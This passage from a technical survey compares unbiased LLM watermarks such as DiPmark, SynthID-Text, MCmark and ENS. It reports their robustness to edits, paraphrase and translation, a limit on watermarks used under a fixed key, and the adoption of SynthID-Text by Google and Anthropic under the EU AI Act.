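| Tokens altered | DiPmark, α = 0.45 | Green list | Hu and colleagues | Kuditipudi and colleagues |
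|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.994 | 0.995 |
| 10% | 0.986 | 0.988 | 0.930 | 0.946 |
| 20% | 0.952 | 0.952 | 0.839 | 0.898 |
| 30% | 0.806 | 0.803 | 0.757 | 0.782 |

An AUC of 0.806 means that a marked text scores higher than an unmarked one about four times in five. A detector needs a much clearer separation between marked and unmarked texts if false accusations against human writers must be rare.

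UWbench reports true positive rates at a 1% false positive rate. With a two-token context and 10% of tokens replaced at random, Wu, Cui and colleagues detected 21% of DiPmark texts at α = 0.4, compared with 75% of green-list texts at δ = 1.5 and 92% at δ = 2. With 30% of tokens replaced, these rates fell to 3%, 38% and 62%.

Random replacement should leave about 73% of the excess in either case, so the edits alone don't give the green list an advantage. A watermark that starts closer to the threshold falls below it sooner. Part of the gap may have existed before editing, but the robustness tables don't include results for the unedited texts.

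Setting δ = 2 also lowers the quality of green-list text, which the comparison with DiPmark does not take into account. At δ = 0.5, the green list's perplexity in UWbench's summarisation test is 6.52, practically the same as DiPmark's 6.53, but only 8% of green-list texts survived the 10% edits, against 21% for DiPmark. DiPmark is thus the stronger mark for a provider who will accept almost no loss of quality, though the green list can be made much more robust if some loss is acceptable.

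### Paraphrase and translation

Wu and colleagues also report AUCs of 0.987, 0.950 and 0.822 for a "paraphrasing attack" that altered 10, 20 and 30% of tokens. These results hardly differ from those for random edits at the same rates. The attack changed at most 30% of tokens, whereas a real paraphrase can change most of the wording.

A harder test is to paraphrase the marked text, usually with DIPPER, a language model built for paraphrasing. DIPPER has separate settings for how much to change a text's wording and order, and Feng and colleagues set both to 20. Their table omits the metric, α and δ, but their other detection tests use the true positive rate at a 1% false positive rate. Schäfer and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini to paraphrase or translate 200-token texts generated by Llama-3.2-3B with α = 0.45, δ = 2 and a three-token context. The next table gives these results and UWbench's for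 α = 0.4 and δ = 2, and includes SynthID, Google DeepMind's watermark.

| Texts and treatment | DiPmark | Green list | SynthID |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Feng and colleagues, 300 tokens** | | | |
| Unaltered | 94.8% | 99.8% | 100% |
| DIPPER, order only | 89.6% | 96.9% | 100% |
| DIPPER, wording only | 65.4% | 71.2% | 97.8% |
| DIPPER, both | 42.8% | 66.5% | 97.2% |
| **Schäfer and colleagues, 200 tokens** | | | |
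| Unaltered | 99.7% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Paraphrase by GPT-4o-mini | 10.0% | 19.9% | 42.3% |
| Translation into German | 0.8% | 2.7% | 2.3% |
| **Wu, Cui and colleagues, about 500 tokens** | | | |
| DIPPER | 0.4% | 1.4% | 3.0% |

DiPmark has the lowest rate in every row. The size of the loss varies widely, and SynthID's rate after DIPPER ranges from 97% in one study to 3% in another. Differences in DIPPER settings and text entropy may both contribute. Detection also improves with length. After combined rewording and reordering, Feng and colleagues detected about 10% of DiPmark texts at 50 tokens, 16% at 100 and 43% at 300.

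The watermark survives in unchanged stretches of text. A stretch of *m* unchanged tokens still contains *m* − *a* tokens with intact contexts. Moving a sentence damages only the few positions at its new boundaries, so reordering alone weakens the watermark only slightly. Rewording breaks up the unchanged stretches, and translation leaves almost none. Schäfer and colleagues detected the watermark in only about 1% of the German and French translations, no more than the nominal false positive rate.

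The detection thresholds come from unmarked English text by the same model, so the true false positive rate may differ after paraphrase or translation. With thresholds set on human writing instead, DiPmark's detection rate was 99.8% before paraphrase and 13.9% after it. In translation it was 1.7% for German and 2.0% for French. Some watermarks in the same test tie their signal to the meaning of the preceding text instead of its exact tokens. The best of these had a detection rate of 65% after paraphrase with the original thresholds, but needed more computation.

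Wu, Cui and colleagues argue that paraphrase is a poor basis for comparing watermarks because its results vary too much. The standard deviation of the *p*-values was roughly four times as large after paraphrase with DIPPER as after random replacement of 30% of the tokens. They therefore prefer random edits, and give DIPPER a fifth of the weight in their overall robustness score.

A successful paraphrase produces a wide spread of *p*-values, so the larger spread doesn't show that the test is unreliable. If a paraphrase removes the watermark completely, the *p*-values should scatter evenly between 0 and 1, as they do for unmarked text, rather than cluster near 0, as they do when the mark survives. Random edits are useful for studying context length because the experimenter controls exactly how many tokens change. But they often ruin the meaning of a text, as Wu, Cui and colleagues acknowledge,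 and someone who wants to pass off machine text as their own needs it to stay readable.

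## Later unbiased watermarks and their use in commercial models, 2024 to 2026

DiPmark preserves the model's distribution only on average over keys, so its guarantee fails for repeated prompts if a provider keeps one key and clears its log of used contexts after each response. The first token then gets the same permutation each time the prompt is repeated. In the earlier example with α = 0.4, the order *c*-*b*-*a* changes the probabilities of *a*, *b* and *c* from 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to 0.9, 0.1 and 0. Under a key that produces this order, no response to that prompt begins with *c*, although the unmarked model would begin one response in five with it.

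### The limit under a fixed key

Every detectable watermark has some version of this problem. In September 2025, Wu, Cui and colleagues proved that no such watermark can preserve the model's distribution when someone repeats a prompt under a fixed key. A detectable watermark has to change the distribution under at least some keys, and repetition exposes the change. The proof measures the overlap between two distributions *P* and *Q* with the Bhattacharyya coefficient:

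BC(*P*, *Q*) = sum over all outcomes of √(*P* · *Q*)

The coefficient is 1 for identical distributions and less than 1 otherwise. For *m* independent responses it becomes BC^*m*, which shrinks towards 0. In the example, the coefficient at the first token is √(0.5 · 0.9) + √(0.3 · 0.1) + 0, or 0.844. After 20 responses it is 0.034. An observer who knew both distributions could then use the first tokens alone to tell the two models apart with at least 98% accuracy.

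A provider can avoid the theorem's conclusion in two ways. It can keep a permanent log of contexts, which violates the theorem's assumption that the generator treats every response alike. It can also use the scheme of Christ and colleagues, which makes the difference infeasible to find without the key. With DiPmark, an observer could find the difference by comparing how often each first word occurs.

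Wu, Cui and colleagues designed their repeated-prompt test to measure this drift. Write Δ for the average absolute difference between two models in their mean score on each prompt. The absolute value stops a rise on one prompt from cancelling a fall on another. Two unmarked runs also differ by chance, so they subtract that difference:

drift = Δ(unmarked, marked) − Δ(unmarked, second unmarked run)

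In their translation test, this gives DiPmark a drift of 1.54 BLEU points at α = 0.4. They also prove a bound on how far chance can move the measure. With BLEU's 100-point scale and the test's 10,000 responses, the 95% bound is about 6.7 points, more than any drift they measured. The two unmarked runs differed by far less, so the real noise is probably much smaller. Still, ten prompts are a small sample for ranking the methods.

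### Stronger signals without bias

DiPmark's detector checks only whether each token is in the favoured half of the vocabulary. A token has a one-in-two chance of being there without a watermark, so each match is weak evidence. Later watermarks provide more evidence per token, either by testing each token many times or by making chance matches rarer.

Google DeepMind published SynthID-Text in *Nature* in 2024. It chooses each token in a tournament of, typically, 30 rounds. In each round, the key and the context colour every token green or red at random. The generator draws two candidates and keeps the green one, or either at random if their colours match. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks*, use a formula for the resulting probabilities:

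*p*′(*x*) = *p*(*x*) · (1 + *g*(*x*) − *q*)

Here *g*(*x*) is 1 for a green token and 0 for a red one, and *q* is the total probability of the green tokens. Suppose only *b* is green in the example. It is chosen unless neither draw picks it, so its probability rises from 0.3 to 1 − 0.7², or 0.51. If all the colours are swapped, its probability falls to 0.09, and the average of the two cases is 0.3 again. The next round starts from the new distribution and uses its own colours.

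A literal 30-round tournament would need 2³⁰ candidates, about a billion, for every token. *An Ensemble Framework for Unbiased Language Model Watermarking* describes this as a major burden, but the formula avoids it by updating the whole distribution 30 times. The detector adds up the green results over all tokens and rounds. One round can make at most three-quarters of tokens green, a weaker signal than DiPmark can produce, but each token contributes 30 results.

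BiMark, by Feng and colleagues, also works in layers. Each layer splits the vocabulary into halves, and a pseudorandom coin flip decides which half gains probability. If the halves have probabilities 0.4 and 0.6, one result might change them to 0.6 and 0.4, and the other to 0.2 and 0.8. These average to the original values. The coin flips can also encode a message, such as the name of the model. The generator combines one bit of the message with a random bit, so the coin stays fair whatever the message is. The detector removes the random bit and recovers each message bit by majority vote. *MC²Mark* (2026) extends layered unbiased watermarking to longer messages by dividing them into segments.

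MCmark (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025, *Improved Unbiased Watermark for Large Language Models*) makes a chance match rarer by dividing the vocabulary into *l* equal-sized segments, of which the key selects one. The generator multiplies that segment's probability by *l*, up to a maximum of 1. If two segments have probabilities 0.3 and 0.7, selecting the first raises it to 0.6 and leaves 0.4 for the second, while selecting the second raises it to 1 and leaves 0 for the first. Each happens for half of all keys, so the first segment averages (0.6 + 0)/2 = 0.3 and the second (0.4 + 1)/2 = 0.7, which are their original probabilities.

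Chen and colleagues argue that MCmark is easier to detect than DiPmark even with two segments, but their formulas show this only for α below 0.5. At α = 0.5 the two methods miss the same share of tokens on average, so MCmark's main advantage comes from using more segments. With 20 segments, an unmarked token matches by chance only 5% of the time. At a 0.1% false positive rate, they detected 98.4% of LLaMA-2 texts marked with MCmark and 78.8% of those marked with DiPmark at α = 0.4.

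Using more segments also has drawbacks. The model's probability spreads less evenly among them, and with *l* segments, a replacement token misses the selected one with probability 1 − 1/*l*. In the tests of Wu, Cui and colleagues, detection after 10% random edits fell from 96% with 10 segments to 71% with 100.

STA-1, which Mao and colleagues presented at the computational linguistics conference ACL in 2025, is designed for low-entropy text. The generator draws a token and, if it is red, draws once more and keeps the second token whatever its colour. A red token therefore appears with probability *R*², where *R* is the total probability of the red tokens. For a given colouring, this is the same as one round of SynthID's tournament. When *R* is one half, STA-1 moves 0.25 of the probability to green tokens, while DiPmark at α = 0.4 moves 0.4. The two rules hardly differ when a red token has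 probability 0.99 and the only alternative is green. The red token's probability then falls to 0.9801 under STA-1 and 0.98 under DiPmark.

The benchmark by Wu, Cui and colleagues compares most of these methods. Detection rates are for texts of about 500 tokens at a 1% false positive rate, and drift is measured in BLEU points after subtracting the difference between unmarked runs.

| Watermark | Texts detected | Drift under one key |
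|---|---|---|
| DiPmark, α = 0.4 | 74% | 1.54 |
| STA-1 | 74% | 0.72 |
| MCmark, 20 segments | 96% | 0.88 |
| SynthID-Text | 97% | 2.41 |
| Green list, δ = 2 | 97% | 1.88 |

SynthID-Text and MCmark match the detection rate of a strong green-list watermark without its average loss of quality. But when a prompt repeats, SynthID-Text's output departs further from the model's original distribution than the green list's does. Its many tournament rounds can leave most of the probability on a few tokens, and under a fixed key these are the same tokens each time.

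### Stacking DiPmark under several keys

The ensemble method ENS, from September 2025, applies an existing watermark several times at each token position. With DiPmark, the first secret key fixes a permutation that is used to reweight the model's distribution. The second key fixes another permutation that is used to reweight the result, and so on. The generator draws a token only after the last reweighting.

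The result is unbiased because DiPmark is unbiased for any distribution it starts from. Write *P*₀ for the model's distribution and *P*ₙ for the distribution after *n* keys. Whatever the earlier keys have done,

E over the *n*-th key of *P*ₙ = *P*ₙ₋₁

Averaging over the previous key then gives *P*ₙ₋₂, and repeating the step leads back to *P*₀. The argument requires independent permutations at each position, which ENS obtains by hashing the same context with separate secret keys. Like DiPmark, ENS leaves repeated contexts unmarked.

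The detector rebuilds the green list for each of the *n* keys and adds up the green counts, so a text of *T* tokens gives *nT* observations. If each key kept the green excess *s* it would have alone, the bound on the *p*-value would improve from exp(−2*Ts*²) to exp(−2*nTs*²). Five keys on 100 tokens would then give the same bound as one key on 500.

The actual gain is smaller. The next table gives detection rates at a guaranteed false positive rate of 0.1% for texts that Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct generated when prompted with passages from C4, a collection of web text. The context was two tokens long, and γ-reweight is DiPmark with α = 0.5.

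| Watermark and length | 1 key | 5 keys | 10 keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiPmark, α = 0.3, 250 tokens | 41% | 75% | 74% |
| DiPmark, α = 0.4, 250 tokens | 50% | 75% | 71% |
| γ-reweight, 250 tokens | 52% | 74% | 66% |
| DiPmark, α = 0.3, 500 tokens | 72% | 96% | 93% |
| DiPmark, α = 0.4, 500 tokens | 80% | 94% | 92% |
| γ-reweight, 500 tokens | 81% | 94% | 89% |

The ENS paper explains the decline by counting the tokens that are green under every key. Each key halves their number, so with ten keys only about 49 remain in a vocabulary of 50,000, and these will rarely include a likely next token. If each key multiplies the probability of these tokens by 1.8, the calculation gives 4.75 as the best number of keys. The figure of 1.8 is only an illustration, and the calculation ignores tokens that are green under most but not all keys.

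Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain this more generally in *More Haste, Less Speed*. An unbiased reweighting can never raise entropy on average. Entropy is concave, so the average entropy of several distributions is at most the entropy of their average, which here is the original distribution. In the example with *a*, *b* and *c*, one application of DiPmark at α = 0.4 lowers the entropy from 1.49 bits to an average of 0.92 bits over all six permutations. This leaves less entropy for the second key, and less still for the third.

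The table is consistent with this explanation. γ-reweight, the strongest setting, has the highest detection rate with one key, but it uses up entropy fastest, so it has the lowest rate with ten. The best number of keys also depends on the model. On Mistral-7B texts of 250 tokens, at a false positive rate of 0.01%, DiPmark's detection rate at α = 0.4 rose from 9% with one key to 35.5% with four, then fell to 33.6% with five.

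*More Haste, Less Speed* proposes weakening every layer as a remedy. If a watermark has no strength setting, the generator mixes the reweighted distribution with the unmarked one, which keeps the watermark unbiased. A mixture with 80% of SynthID's reweighting raised the detection rate from 75% to 80% on 150-token Llama texts at a 0.1% false positive rate. It made little difference on 250-token texts, where the detection rate was already 94%.

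Stacking helps DiPmark a great deal, but its successors still perform better. In the same 250-token test, SynthID-Text with 30 rounds and MCmark with a single key each reached 94%, and three keys raised MCmark to 96%. In the ENS experiments, paraphrasing by GPT-4o-mini still lowered detection to 7% for five-key DiPmark at α = 0.4, 25% for SynthID-Text and 40% for three-key MCmark.

### Marking pairs of tokens

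*TTMark* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) treats two adjacent tokens as one choice and applies an unbiased watermark to the pairs. The generator computes each possible pair's probability by multiplying the first token's probability by the probability of the second given the first. Because the watermark preserves the distribution of the pairs, it also preserves the distribution of the individual tokens.

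This helps most at low entropy, where the expected evidence from one choice grows roughly in proportion to its entropy *h*. With *T* separate tokens, the detector's total score is proportional to *Th*/√*T*, or √*T* · *h*. With *T*/2 pairs, each with entropy 2*h*, the score is proportional to √(2*T*) · *h*. This is larger by a factor of √2, the same gain as doubling the length of the text.

The second token's probabilities depend on the first, so the generator must run the model on every candidate for the first token. Common sampling settings discard unlikely tokens, leaving few candidates, which TTMark evaluates together in one pass. On 200-token Llama texts at a 0.1% false positive rate, TTMark raised detection from 47% to 68% for stacked DiPmark and from 72% to 88% for SynthID-Text. Under stricter sampling settings on Qwen2.5-7B, which left about 1.4 candidates per step, detection of stacked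 DiPmark rose only from 9% to 18%.

Pairing also makes the detector more complicated. One inserted token shifts the boundary of every later pair, so for edited text TTMark searches for the best alignment. This search also raises the scores of unmarked text, so the false positive rate has to be measured instead of calculated from a formula.

### Commercial use and the EU marking duty

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required providers serving the EU market to mark AI-generated content. The duty extends beyond text, and United Nations University notes that Google must do more than Anthropic to comply because Gemini also produces audio and video. In July, about 190 organisations, including Anthropic, signed the accompanying Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content.

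Anthropic announced on 14 August 2026, in *How Claude’s text watermark works*, that it would use a version of SynthID-Text. It applies the watermark worldwide because it has no lasting way to limit it by region. Campus Technology's *Anthropic Adding Invisible Watermarks to Claude-Generated Text* (2026) describes SynthID-Text as open source. Google has used SynthID on Gemini's text since 2024, according to Every's *Claude’s Text Watermarking, Explained* (2026). OpenAI adopted SynthID in May 2026 for images rather than text, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude’s output worldwide*.

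Most of the limits Anthropic lists come from low entropy. Short texts contain too few choices for confident detection. Factual passages carry a sparser mark, since only "Mathematica" can follow "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia". Code usually has to be exact, so the mark can appear mainly in comments and other arbitrary wording. If Claude only corrects a person's grammar, the mark can appear only in the corrections. Light editing probably leaves some of the watermark in place, but a complete rewrite removes it. A positive result shows that Claude was probably involved, but not whether it wrote the text or heavily edited it.

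Anthropic reports no effect on quality in its internal tests. It also cites Google's experiment with live Gemini traffic, in which users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings showed no significant difference. That is good evidence about average quality but weak evidence about drift on a single repeated prompt. Anthropic has not published its production settings, so outsiders cannot calculate how much Claude's answers drift this way.

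By early December 2026, the list of watermarked models in Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* had grown to 19, from Claude Opus 3 to Claude Fable 5.2. The watermark also covers supported models that customers use through Amazon, Google and Microsoft. On six older models, it may be unreliable if the user changes sampling settings such as the temperature, which controls how strongly the model favours likely tokens.

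Watermark detection is in private preview for regulators, law enforcement, media, fact-checkers, researchers, educational organisations, EU civil society groups, and selected companies that must check their own output. Anyone else can only register interest. Anthropic's free public checker reads the signed labels attached to files, not the watermark in text.

Nothing in these announcements indicates that DiPmark is in use. Anthropic and Google both chose SynthID, and Anthropic traces its method to Aaronson's 2022 proposal. DiPmark's commercial use is unconfirmed, though another signatory of the Code could be using it without naming it.
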